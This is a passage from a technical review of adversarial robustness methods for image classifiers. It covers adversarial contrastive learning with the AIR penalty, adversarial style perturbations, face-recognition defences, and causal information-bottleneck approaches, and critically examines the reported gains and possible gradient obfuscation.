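Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) adds such changes during pre-training. PGD perturbs both views of an image, each by at most 8/255, to raise the contrastive loss, so the attack needs no labels. ACL then minimises the sum of the contrastive losses on the natural and attacked views. A later variant, DynACL, starts with strong augmentations and gradually weakens them while shifting weight from the natural views to the attacked ones.

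Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, extended ReLIC's penalty to this setting. Their graph adds these arrows to the basic one, with θ for the network's parameters:

image, θ → attacked image

image, attacked image → proxy label

The arrows into the proxy label stand for the predictions that the network learns. With x for the image, x′ for the attacked image and r for the proxy label, Xu and colleagues write

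P(r | x) = P(r | x′) · P(x′ | x)

They then require the right-hand side to stay the same when style changes. With subscripts i and j for two augmentations, the criterion is

Pᵢ(r | x′) · Pᵢ(x′ | x) = Pⱼ(r | x′) · Pⱼ(x′ | x)

Adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR) penalises violations with a KL divergence:

AIR(ε) = KL( Pᵢ(r | x′) · Pᵢ(x′ | x) ‖ Pⱼ(r | x′) · Pⱼ(x′ | x) )

With ε at zero there is no attack, x′ equals x, and the penalty reduces to one on natural images, which Xu and colleagues identify with ReLIC's. The full loss uses both versions, each with a weight of 0.5 in the main experiments:

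ACL loss + λ₁ · AIR(0) + λ₂ · AIR(ε)

### A product where a sum belongs

The equation for P(r | x) is not generally true. If the image affects the proxy label only through the attacked image, the right expression is a sum over all the attacked images that the attack might produce:

P(r | x) = Σₓ′ P(r | x′) · P(x′ | x)

Suppose the attack produces one of two images with equal probability, and the network gives the proxy label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.7 on the other. The joint probabilities of each attacked image and the label are then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, both well below their sum of 0.8.

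The two expressions agree if the attack always produces the same x′ from the same x, because the sum then has a single term and P(x′ | x) is 1. They also agree in the unusual case where the label has zero probability on every other attacked image. PGD with a random starting point can produce different images from the same x. If it always produced the same one, P(x′ | x) would always be 1 and there would be nothing in that factor to regularise. The equation also leaves out the direct arrow from the image to the proxy label in the paper's graph.

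This matters less for training than it might seem, because the network never computes the attack's real probabilities. Xu and colleagues replace both factors with similarities between features. For P(r | x′), they use the similarity between the attacked view and the original image, which stands in for content. For P(x′ | x), they use the similarity between the attacked view and the same view before the attack. They exponentiate each similarity and divide the result by the total for the whole batch.

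Each factor is therefore an image's share of the batch's total similarity, with every image compared only with its own versions. ReLIC's probabilities compare one image with many candidates, so even AIR(0) is not quite ReLIC's penalty. If a change of style lowered every image's similarity by 0.2, all the shares would stay the same and AIR would be zero. AIR penalises style changes that affect some images more than others, but it does not directly pull attacked features towards natural ones.

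The products also don't add up to 1 over the batch, so the formula is not a true KL divergence and can be negative. In a batch of two images, suppose augmentation i gives shares of (0.9, 0.1) for one factor and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, while augmentation j gives (0.5, 0.5) for both. The products are (0.09, 0.09) and (0.25, 0.25), and the penalty is −0.18, so the loss would reward a difference between the styles. In practice the effect appears small. When Xu and colleagues penalised the two factors separately, which gives ordinary KL divergences, ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.55% instead of 38.70%.

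### Accuracy by type of fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-18 networks and fine-tuned them in three ways. They trained a linear classifier on natural images, a linear classifier on attacked images, or the whole network on attacked images. These are the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, without and with the two penalties.

| Fine-tuning | Pre-training | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with | Clean, without | Clean, with |
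|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, natural images | ACL | 37.39 | 38.89 | 78.27 | 80.03 |
| Linear, natural images | DynACL | 45.05 | 45.17 | 75.39 | 78.08 |
| Linear, attacked images | ACL | 40.61 | 41.39 | 75.56 | 78.29 |
| Linear, attacked images | DynACL | 45.65 | 46.01 | 72.90 | 77.42 |
| Whole network, attacked images | ACL | 49.42 | 49.84 | 82.14 | 82.42 |
| Whole network, attacked images | DynACL | 50.52 | 50.60 | 81.86 | 82.14 |

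Every result improved, but clean accuracy rose much more than robust accuracy. The largest gain in clean accuracy was 4.52 points, for DynACL with a linear classifier trained on attacked images. Full fine-tuning removes most of the benefit. Clean accuracy then rises by only 0.28 points with either kind of pre-training, and DynACL gains less than 0.1 points under AutoAttack. This may be because adversarial training with labels can learn the same feature properties without the penalty.

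STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, does not fit this pattern, because full fine-tuning gave DynACL its largest robust gain there, from 45.64% to 48.10%. On CIFAR-100, the robust gains were between 0.4 and 1.3 points across all three kinds of fine-tuning.

The comparisons on these datasets are not fully matched. Xu and colleagues downloaded the baselines' pre-trained weights and trained only their own versions. Their DynACL code also leaves out a stop-gradient and a second, slowly updated encoder. They repeated the fine-tuning three times but not the pre-training, so their reported standard deviations, mostly below 0.2, do not include variation between pre-training runs, which could easily account for a gain of 0.12 points.

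The Imagenette results probably give a fairer estimate of the effect than the CIFAR-10 figures for DynACL, because they pre-trained both networks themselves. With a linear classifier, the penalties raised DynACL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.15% to 58.34% on ResNet-18 and from 58.98% to 60.10% on ResNet-50. Clean accuracy rose by about one point on each.

Testing with only one of AutoAttack's four attacks would also have made the improvement look several times larger. On CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier, DynACL gained between 0.5 and 0.9 points under each attack separately, but only 0.12 points when an image had to be classified correctly under all four.

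Xu and colleagues also varied the two weights for ACL on CIFAR-10. With only the penalty on natural images, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 37.04% and 37.55%, compared with 37.39% without any penalty, while clean accuracy rose by up to 0.9 points. With only the adversarial penalty, at a weight of 0.5, accuracy was 38.70% under AutoAttack and 79.96% on clean images, nearly the same as with both penalties. So making natural images less sensitive to augmentation hardly changed robustness to pixel attacks. The adversarial penalty did improve it, and is also the only part of the loss that compares attacked images with natural ones.

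### Transfer to other datasets and to corruptions

The gains are larger when pre-training and fine-tuning use different datasets. The largest came from pre-training with ACL on CIFAR-10 and then training a linear classifier on attacked STL-10 images. Clean accuracy rose from 51.71% to 62.03%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 27.17% to 30.06%. For DynACL, the same transfer added 7.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points under AutoAttack. The gains in robust accuracy were again smaller with full fine-tuning, at 1.6 points for ACL and 0.4 for DynACL.

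Part of this advantage seems to depend on how well the fine-tuning works. Xu and colleagues noticed that results on the new dataset were sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so they repeated the DynACL tests with AutoLoRa, a method that chooses these settings automatically. For transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, the leads under AutoAttack changed as follows:

| Fine-tuning | Lead with fixed settings | Lead with AutoLoRa |
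|---|---|---|
| Linear, natural images | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Linear, attacked images | 2.11 | 0.31 |
| Whole network, attacked images | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The baseline gained most from better settings. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to STL-10, AIR's leads in robust accuracy were already below 0.4 points and stayed there. In one of those tests, with a linear classifier trained on attacked images, clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower with the penalties than without them. AIR may make features easier to fine-tune with poorly chosen settings, which is useful but different from making them more robust.

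The penalties' gains on common corruptions mostly track their gains in clean accuracy. ACL with a linear classifier trained on natural images gained 2.0 points on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 1.5 on severely corrupted ones, while its clean accuracy rose by 1.8. The largest gain on severe corruptions was 6.2 points, for ACL on CIFAR-100 with a linear classifier trained on attacked images. Clean accuracy rose by 4.4 points in that case, so some of the improvement may be specific to corruptions. The penalties lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.4 to 2.3 points when DynACL was transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier trained on attacked images, so the improvement is not as consistent as Xu and colleagues say.

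Results for individual corruptions show that the invariance is limited. With the penalties and a linear classifier, DynACL classified 70.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under severe Gaussian noise, but only 30.2% in severe fog and 18.2% at severely reduced contrast. Fog and contrast are closer to the everyday meaning of style than noise is, but the penalties raised accuracy by 3.9 points in fog and just 0.6 at low contrast.

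### Letting an adversary choose the style

Random augmentations may miss the style changes that do the most harm. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) searches for these changes with an adversary that alters features instead of pixels. The method relies on a finding from style transfer that the mean and variance of each channel in a network's feature maps carry much of an image's style. Replacing a photograph's means and variances with those of a painting, then decoding the features into an image, produces the same scene in the painting's style.

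Their method, adversarial batch normalisation (AdvBN), splits a pre-trained network in two and changes the features f in between. With μ for a channel's mean over the batch, the changed features are

f′ = δ_σ · (f − μ) + δ_μ · μ

where PGD chooses δ_σ and δ_μ for every channel to raise the classification loss. If both equal 1, nothing changes. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and takes the values 1 and 3. With δ_σ at 2 and δ_μ at 0.5, the mean falls to 1, the distances from it double, and the values become −1 and 3. The later layers then train on both the original and the changed features, with separate normalisation layers for each.

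The best setting allowed both multipliers to differ from 1 by up to 1.1, a change large enough for δ_σ to reach 0. The channel then has the same value everywhere and carries no information, so the adversary can remove content as well as style.

Shu and colleagues compared AdvBN with adversarial training on pixels, using ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet images. Lower scores are better in the ImageNet-C column, and the other columns show accuracy in per cent.

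| Training | ImageNet-C error | Instagram filters | Sketches | Painted styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 67.2 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 73.7 | 68.2 | 25.3 | 9.1 |
| AdvBN | 72.7 | 69.5 | 27.9 | 11.9 |

Training against pixel attacks slightly improves accuracy on images whose style has changed, by 1.0 to 1.7 points, while AdvBN improves it by 2.3 to 4.5 points. Even so, a network that classifies 11.9% of painted images correctly is far from invariant to style.

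The layer at which the adversary acts also affects accuracy. With AutoAugment, a set of learned augmentations, moving AdvBN one stage deeper raised accuracy on painted styles from 14.1% to 19.5% and on sketches from 30.3% to 33.2%, but lowered it on filtered photographs from 71.1% to 70.2%. Moving it another stage deeper lowered accuracy on all three. No single layer's means and variances seem to capture every kind of style.

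A related method, AdvStyle, changes the statistics of each image separately. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) adapts the idea to microscope images of cells, where the unwanted variation comes from differences between experimental batches.

Shu and colleagues' main experiments do not test AdvBN networks against pixel attacks, although there is reason to think AdvBN training might help. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that PGD perturbations of CIFAR-10 images also shift the means and variances of a network's features away from the values stored during training. Accuracy under attack rose when the features were normalised with statistics from the attacked batch instead of the stored values. If these statistics count as style, then pixel attacks do change style, contrary to an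 assumption in the ICLR version of CausalAdv. But pixel attacks can also change features without changing their means and variances, and AdvBN does not train against those changes.

### Semantic edits and pixel changes in face recognition

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (September 2026) trained face-recognition networks on edits of both kinds in *STYLEAT*, a defence that allows a closer look at the overlap. These networks decide whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the similarity of their features with a threshold.

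The BoundStyle attack uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates faces from lists of numbers called latent codes. The attack finds a code that reproduces a given photograph, then changes the code to make the face less similar to another photograph of the same person. A limit β caps the size of the change. The main directions the attack found correspond to age, lighting, pose and facial structure.

The defence, StyleAT, adds up three losses: one on clean photographs, one on photographs edited with BoundStyle, and one on edited photographs with a PGD perturbation of up to 24/255 on top. For the ResNet network the weights are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. Each part is a triplet loss,

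max( 0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + margin )

where a and p show the same person and n is the most similar photograph of someone else in the batch. If the similarities are 0.5 to n and 0.6 to p, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once p is more similar than n by at least the margin.

Shapira and colleagues also tested against DiffPrivate, an attack that edits faces with a diffusion model and was not used in training. It makes visible edits but also appears to add fine noise, because filters such as JPEG compression weaken it considerably but barely affect BoundStyle. Comparing the two attacks helps to separate robustness to style from robustness to pixel changes. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that the ResNet network recognised after an attack on one photograph of each pair. DOA is an earlier defence that trains on adversarial patches.

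| Attack and limit | No defence | DOA | StyleAT without pixel loss | Full StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5 | 35.4 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 54.2 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 47.2 |

Adding the pixel loss changed accuracy against BoundStyle by at most about one point in either direction, or about two of the 216 test pairs. Pixel training thus gave no measurable extra protection against semantic edits, but it added 7 to 9 points of accuracy against the three strongest DiffPrivate attacks.

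Training on semantic edits alone helped against DiffPrivate by 4 to 8 points. Robustness to style could also protect against pixel noise, or the gain could equally come from resistance to DiffPrivate's visible edits. Testing with a plain PGD attack would separate the two explanations, but Shapira and colleagues do not report one. To test whether pixel robustness extends to semantic edits, they use DOA as a stand-in for training on pixels alone. DOA training helped against DiffPrivate but made the network weaker against the stronger BoundStyle attacks, so they conclude that pixel robustness does not extend to large semantic edits. This evidence is indirect, because DOA's patches are quite different from small changes to every pixel.

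StyleAT's gains were smaller on a second dataset, VGG-Face. Against BoundStyle with a limit of 3, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 35.3%, a gain of one pair out of 156.

The larger edits probably also change more than style. In one study, 181 people judged about 85% of unedited pairs correctly, 64.8% of pairs with a BoundStyle edit at a limit of 1, and 33.2% at a limit of 3. StyleAT trains with a limit of 3, though with just three attack steps, so some edited faces that its loss treats as the same person may no longer look like that person.

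### Stylised training images

A simpler approach is to change the style of the training images. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They divided street scenes into random cells and transferred the style of a different painting to each cell, which disrupts texture but keeps most shapes. The loss has no penalty for sensitivity to style, so the network is trained only to classify the pixels correctly despite the altered textures.

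This made the networks much more robust to corruptions such as noise and reduced contrast. Accuracy here is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged. Across all corruptions, a convolutional network kept an average of 54% of its original score after training on images with 16 painted cells, compared with 27% after ordinary training. But its score on unmodified images fell from 74.4% to 63.4%. Painting only half the cells kept that score at 71.1%.

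The stylised networks also kept more of their accuracy under FGSM, by up to 58% in relative terms for untargeted attacks. A weaker reliance on texture probably doesn't explain this. Hamscher and colleagues scored each network from 0 to 1 for how much it relied on shape instead of texture. The networks with the highest scores, above 0.8, had trained on images with the texture smoothed away and were the least robust to FGSM. The most robust convolutional networks had trained with a quarter or half of the cells painted and scored only 0.61 and 0.66. Painting whole images in a single style did not make the convolutional network more robust to FGSM.

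Some results also suggest that FGSM was failing as an attack. Against the stylised transformer networks, accuracy fell to about 80% of its normal level at the smallest perturbation and then hardly changed as the limit grew sixteenfold. When the attack targeted a particular wrong class, accuracy rose with larger perturbations. An attacker with a larger limit can always choose a smaller change, so a well-executed attack cannot become less effective as the limit grows. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that FGSM's single step overshoots. PGD would avoid that problem, but they did not test it, so the robustness they measured may not survive a stronger attack.

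## Information bottlenecks with a causal penalty

Another way to stop a network relying on style is to limit how much information its features contain about the image. An information bottleneck is a loss that does this by keeping information about the label and discarding the rest. It cannot separate content from style on its own, so CausalIB adds a penalty derived from a causal graph. CausalIB outperforms the plain bottleneck in its paper's tests, but the penalty does not measure reliance on style, and its networks are far less robust than adversarially trained ones.

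### Mutual information and the bottleneck loss

The mutual information between two variables X and Z measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [ p(x, z) / (p(x) · p(z)) ]

Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent. If X is a fair coin toss and Z is an exact copy of it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the copy is right only 90% of the time, it falls to 0.53 bits.

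For an image X, a label Y and features Z, the bottleneck loss is

− I(Z; Y) + α · I(Z; X)

The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second penalizes the features by α for every bit of information they contain about the image.

Suppose photographs show a cat or a dog, on grass or indoors, with all four combinations equally common. Features that record both facts carry 2 bits about the image and 1 bit about the label, so at α = 0.1 the loss is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. Features that record only the animal have a lower loss, −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. With α above 1, the best features would record nothing.

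The background is easy to discard here because it is unrelated to the label. But if dogs are usually on grass and some animals are hard to make out, the grass helps to predict the label. The loss may then favour keeping it, because mutual information measures association, not causation.

### The variational form

Computing mutual information exactly is impractical for a deep network. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) replaces both terms with bounds that are easy to compute. For each image, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every feature, then draws the feature from that normal distribution. The loss for one image is

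average over the noise of CE(q(z), y) + α · KL( p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

where q(z) stands for the class probabilities computed from the noisy features, and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution that is the same for every image. The cross-entropy gives a lower limit on the information about the label, apart from a constant, because an imperfect classifier can only understate what the features hold. The KL term gives an upper limit on the information about the image.

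For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL term is (μ² + σ² − 1)/2 − ln σ. This equals 2.32 for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and falls to zero for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, when the feature is pure noise. Moving a feature away from noise therefore increases the penalty, so training should do this only where it helps to predict the label.

It was reasonable to expect this to help against attacks. Features that record fewer details of an image leave an attacker less to manipulate, and a classifier trained on noisy features has to tolerate small shifts in them.

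But a small amount of information can still be easy to change. Any CIFAR-10 classifier's output is one of ten classes, at most 3.3 bits, and attackers change it easily. Mutual information is an average over natural images, whereas an attacker looks for the worst image within a small distance of one. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) points out that the bottleneck loss has no term for perturbed images, so training can put a decision boundary very close to a natural image.

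### Where the early gains came from

Earlier work had reported that bottleneck networks withstood PGD better than adversarially trained networks, with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues retrained such networks and tested them with stronger attacks.

On MNIST, the VIB networks did much better than ordinary ones under FGSM. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image a uniform grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% expected from guessing. But some VIB networks did, which means their gradients were not leading the attack to the strongest changes. At a limit of 0.2, a 40-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to zero once it had enough random restarts.

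For CIFAR-10 they used a variant called the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which compares the features with a normal distribution centred on a different point for each class. Under PGD-20 with a single start, even some of their undefended networks beat the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. A stronger set of attacks, including two from AutoAttack, reduced the accuracy of those undefended networks to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed, and the best of them kept 15.8%. Plots for that network showed a loss surface that was flat around the image, which gives a gradient attack little information about how to change the image.

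Korshunova and colleagues concluded that gradient obfuscation had probably inflated the earlier results. They left open whether bottlenecks add any robustness, since 15.8% is well above zero, and suggested combining bottlenecks with adversarial training or a curvature penalty.

They also built a small problem that a bottleneck ought to solve. The label is +1 or −1. One input always has the same sign as the label and a size anywhere up to 10. Another has the same sign as the label 90% of the time and a size of at most 1. The sign of the larger input is enough to determine the label, and an attacker who can shift each input by 1 could flip that sign in only a tenth of cases. An ideal bottleneck would ignore the smaller, more fragile input, but a simple VIB classifier used it as well, and shifting that input was enough to cause misclassification.

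### Style as a common cause

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, blame this kind of failure on spurious correlation. Their graph differs from the one behind CausalAdv:

style → image → prediction

style → prediction

In CausalAdv's graph, style and label are independent until we condition on the image. The graph here instead treats style as a confounder, a common cause of image and prediction, so style and label are correlated across the whole data set. This suits the example of dogs that mostly appear on grass.

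The direct arrow from style to prediction is hard to justify, though. A network computes its prediction from the image alone, so style can affect the prediction only through the image. If the last node stood for the true label instead, the arrow would mean that grass in the background is part of what makes an animal a dog.

Hua and colleagues use an instrumental variable to remove the influence of style without observing it. An instrumental variable changes the suspected cause, is independent of the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Suppose healthier patients are more likely to take a medicine, so comparing patients who take it with those who don't is misleading. The instrument is a lottery that offers the medicine to some patients. Half of those offered it take it, and nobody else can get it. If recovery is 10 percentage points more common among patients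 who were offered the medicine, and the medicine has the same effect on everyone, then taking it raises the chance of recovery by 10 / 0.5 = 20 percentage points.

For images, the argument uses a linear model. Let s be style and r the instrument, and suppose that

image = s + r

prediction = 2 × image + 3s

If only style varies, raising s from 0 to 1 moves the image from 0 to 1 and the prediction from 0 to 5, so the image appears to have an effect of 5. If s instead stays at 1 and r rises from 0 to 1, the image moves from 1 to 2 and the prediction from 5 to 7. Dividing the change in the prediction by the change in the image then gives 2, the image's own effect, without any measurement of style.

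### From the quotient to a penalty

CausalIB uses Gaussian noise in the features as the instrument. It builds on VIB, which already draws noisy features, and compares the output f at the noisy features with the output at the unperturbed features z. For a noise value rᵢ, the estimated effect is

wᵢ = ( f(z + rᵢ) − f(z) ) / rᵢ

The causal penalty adds up the differences between these estimates for different noise values:

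Σ over i ≠ j of ‖ wᵢ − wⱼ ‖

The full loss is the bottleneck loss plus β times this penalty. The idea is that estimates of a true causal effect should not depend on the noise value used.

With one feature, the penalty measures curvature, meaning how far the output departs from a straight line. If f(z) = 5z, every quotient is 5 and the penalty is zero, whether z records the shape of a dog, the colour of the grass or a mixture of the two. If f(z) = z² and z is 1, noise of 0.1 gives a quotient of 2.1 and noise of 0.2 gives 2.2, so the penalty is positive even if z is pure content.

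The argument fails even under the linear model. In the example above, the model's assumptions let the quotient correctly isolate the image's own effect of 2. But the quotient would also be 2 for every noise value if style's direct effect were 300 instead of 3. The penalty depends only on whether the quotient varies, so it would be zero in both cases and would not push training to reduce the influence of style.

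With many features, the penalty probably also discourages sensitivity to noise in general, which might well help against attacks. Hua and colleagues take r to be the magnitude of the noise, which ignores its direction. Suppose f = 5z₁ + z₂. Noise of size 0.1 in the first feature gives a quotient of 5, the same amount in the second gives 1, and reversing the noise gives −5 and −1. The penalty is therefore large even though f is linear, and it disappears only if the output stops responding to the features. The penalty also does not distinguish features that record content from those that record style.

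### Masks instead of noise

The penalty adapts an earlier method called CiiV. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021), which introduced CiiV, argues against adding noise to images because the effect is as hard to interpret as an adversarial perturbation and gives the network no useful guidance. CiiV's instrumental variable is a mask that imitates the retina, sampling an image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere.

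CiiV assumes that evidence from a real object grows in proportion to how much of the image a mask covers, while a small local pattern is either captured or missed. If one mask covers 60% of an image and another covers 30%, the features under the first should be twice those under the second, and the loss penalises any departure from that ratio. The assumption is debatable, but it favours structures spread across the image over local texture. Hua and colleagues moved the instrument from the image to the features, arguing that a network represents concepts in its features. This change gave up the spatial assumption that CiiV uses to distinguish between patterns.

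On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Tang and colleagues report that CiiV without adversarial training reaches 43.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as their adversarially trained network (43.18%), and that its clean accuracy is three points higher. On CIFAR-100, most of the robustness came from training on masked images, which reached 18.32% under AutoAttack without the penalty, compared with zero for an undefended network. Adding the penalty raised this to 23.05%.

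### What CausalIB gains

Hua and colleagues tested their method mainly on small networks. For CIFAR-10, they used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.06 | 30.48 | 0.12 | 0.0 |
| VIB | 91.93 | 41.89 | 22.81 | 18.60 |
| CiiV | 89.50 | 52.95 | 33.62 | 26.33 |
| CausalIB | 91.76 | 54.11 | 35.89 | 28.7 |
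| Adversarial training on PGD-20 | 85.39 | 65.91 | 61.20 | – |

CausalIB beats the plain bottleneck by 13 points under PGD-20 and by 10 under AutoAttack, with almost the same clean accuracy. It is 25 points behind adversarial training under PGD-20 but is 6 points ahead on clean images.

The adversarial training results look unreliable. AlexNet's score of 61.20% would make it far more robust than the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 45.8% under PGD-20. Tang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the same way, and it scored only 47.19% under PGD-10, a weaker attack. A second network, trained on FGSM images, classified 86.32% of FGSM images correctly but only 85.49% of clean ones, so the attack made images slightly easier for it to classify. If the attacks in these tests were weak, CausalIB's PGD-20 figure is also too high.

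On the larger WRN-34-10 network, CausalIB reached 34.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, CiiV 34.20% and VIB 26.58%. The CausalAdv paper lists 49.58% for the Mądry method on the same architecture and at the same perturbation limit. CausalIB was thus about 15 points less robust but 6 points more accurate on clean images (92.66% compared with 86.63%). The comparison is imperfect because different groups trained the two networks.

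On CIFAR-100 the advantage in clean accuracy disappears. With a ResNet-34, CausalIB lowered clean accuracy from 70.10% to 52.58% and had 20.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 57.75% and 24.01% for the Mądry method, both higher, on a smaller ResNet-18.

For MNIST, Hua and colleagues used a network with three fully connected layers and a perturbation limit of 50/255. CausalIB scored 81.07% under FGSM, which takes one step, compared with 78.31% for adversarial training on PGD-20. Under PGD-20, which takes twenty steps, CausalIB scored only 53.71%, compared with 69.84% for adversarial training. CausalIB is therefore more convincing as a defence against FGSM than as a robust classifier. Its MNIST score under AutoAttack, 95.10%, is much higher only because that test uses a limit of 8/255,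 at which an undefended network still scores 56.01%.

This MNIST experiment closely resembles the one in which Korshunova and colleagues reduced a VIB network's accuracy to zero. Both used a three-layer network and a perturbation limit of about 0.2. Hua and colleagues measured 41.84% accuracy for VIB under PGD-20, but more restarts would probably have lowered that figure considerably, and the same may be true for CausalIB.

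### How the two weights interact

The MNIST ablation varies the bottleneck weight α and the penalty weight β.

| α | β | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.11 | 6.76 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 94.62 | 42.99 | 16.88 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 98.41 | 63.61 | 38.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 98.85 | 81.07 | 53.71 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 92.69 | 68.32 | 20.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95.62 | 74.86 | 29.65 |

At an α of 0.05, a small penalty raises accuracy under PGD-20 by 15 points, while a penalty twenty times larger lowers it by more than that. The results at an α of 0.01 are more troubling. Hua and colleagues found that the plain bottleneck works best at this value, and in their main comparison its accuracy was 66.06% under FGSM and 41.84% under PGD-20. Adding the penalty at the same α therefore seems to raise accuracy under FGSM by 9 points and lower it under PGD-20 by 12. It is hard to see why the stronger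 attack would become more effective if the penalty removed the network's reliance on style. Gradient obfuscation could produce this pattern, because it often hinders single-step attacks more than multi-step ones.

### Checking for obfuscation

Hua and colleagues knew of the earlier findings and listed four checks. Accuracy is higher under FGSM than under PGD-20, and higher under black-box attacks than under white-box attacks. It is also higher under weak attacks than under strong ones, which repeats the first check. Accuracy falls to the level of guessing or below when the perturbation limit is very large.

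The black-box result offers limited reassurance. CausalIB scored 36.02% under black-box PGD-20 and 35.89% under the white-box version, so seeing the network's gradients gave the attacker almost no advantage. In the CausalAdv tests, the difference was 28 points. The plain bottleneck scored lower under black-box FGSM (39.40%) than under white-box FGSM (41.89%), which is one of the warning signs described by Athalye and colleagues. The black-box attacks were unusually effective, reducing the undefended network's score to 0.52%. This partly explains why the black-box and white-box results are so close, but it also makes the check less informative.

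Even passing such a checklist would not be conclusive. Parametric noise injection, a defence that adds Gaussian noise inside the network as CausalIB does, had passed a list of five checks, but Popovic and colleagues present it as a counterexample. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with adversarial training throughout, and then attacked the networks using gradients averaged over many draws of the noise.

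Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the loss at an average rate of 0.2, but noise in the network gives each measurement of that rate a standard deviation of 1. If the measurements are normally distributed, a single one has the wrong sign 42% of the time. The average of 25 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its sign is wrong 16% of the time.

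With a perturbation limit of 4/255, adding noise to layer outputs appeared to raise accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.94% to 55.12%. But accuracy was 42.64% when the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, so the noise had made the network less robust. Noise in the weights showed the same reversal, with accuracy falling from 60.60% to 44.50% when the attack averaged its gradients. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checks, but warn that even this will not catch every case.

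How much this matters for CausalIB depends on whether the network samples noise at test time. If it draws fresh noise for each prediction, an attack should average over that noise. If it uses the mean of each feature, averaging is unnecessary, and the main danger is the flat loss surface that Korshunova and colleagues found, which an attack should address with restarts and different losses.

The attack that Hua and colleagues call adaptive in their appendix is the standard Carlini-Wagner attack with 20 steps. Its description includes no step specific to CausalIB, such as averaging over the feature noise. The attack was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 35.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 28.7%.

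AutoAttack gives better evidence that some of the robustness is real, because one of its components needs no gradients. However, the VIB networks in this paper kept between 18.6% and 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best CEB network of Korshunova and colleagues kept 15.8% under an ensemble with several restarts. The methods and networks differ, but a less thorough attack could also explain the higher figures.

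### Adding the penalty to adversarial training

Hua and colleagues listed the gap to adversarial training among their method's shortcomings and proposed combining the two. The journal version, *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025), combines them. It keeps the instrumental variable and the division into robust and non-robust features, adds experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, and applies the method to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. Yan and colleagues write in the abstract, without giving figures, that the penalty can improve robustness with both natural and adversarial training. The combination allows a cleaner test of the penalty, because the robustness from adversarial training does not depend on obfuscated gradients. Testing two adversarially trained networks that differ only in the penalty with AutoAttack would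 show how much robustness the penalty adds.

Tang and colleagues report that adding CiiV to adversarial training on ResNet-18 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.18% to 54.21% on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy from 83.94% to 81.35%. The baseline for this 11-point gain is weak, since Kuang and colleagues measured 47.73% for the same kind of training on a similar network. Without adversarial training, CiiV reached only 33.14% on a ResNet-34 when Hua and colleagues retrained it, ten points below the original result on the smaller ResNet-18. An independent attack designed for CiiV's masks is needed to confirm the 54.21%.

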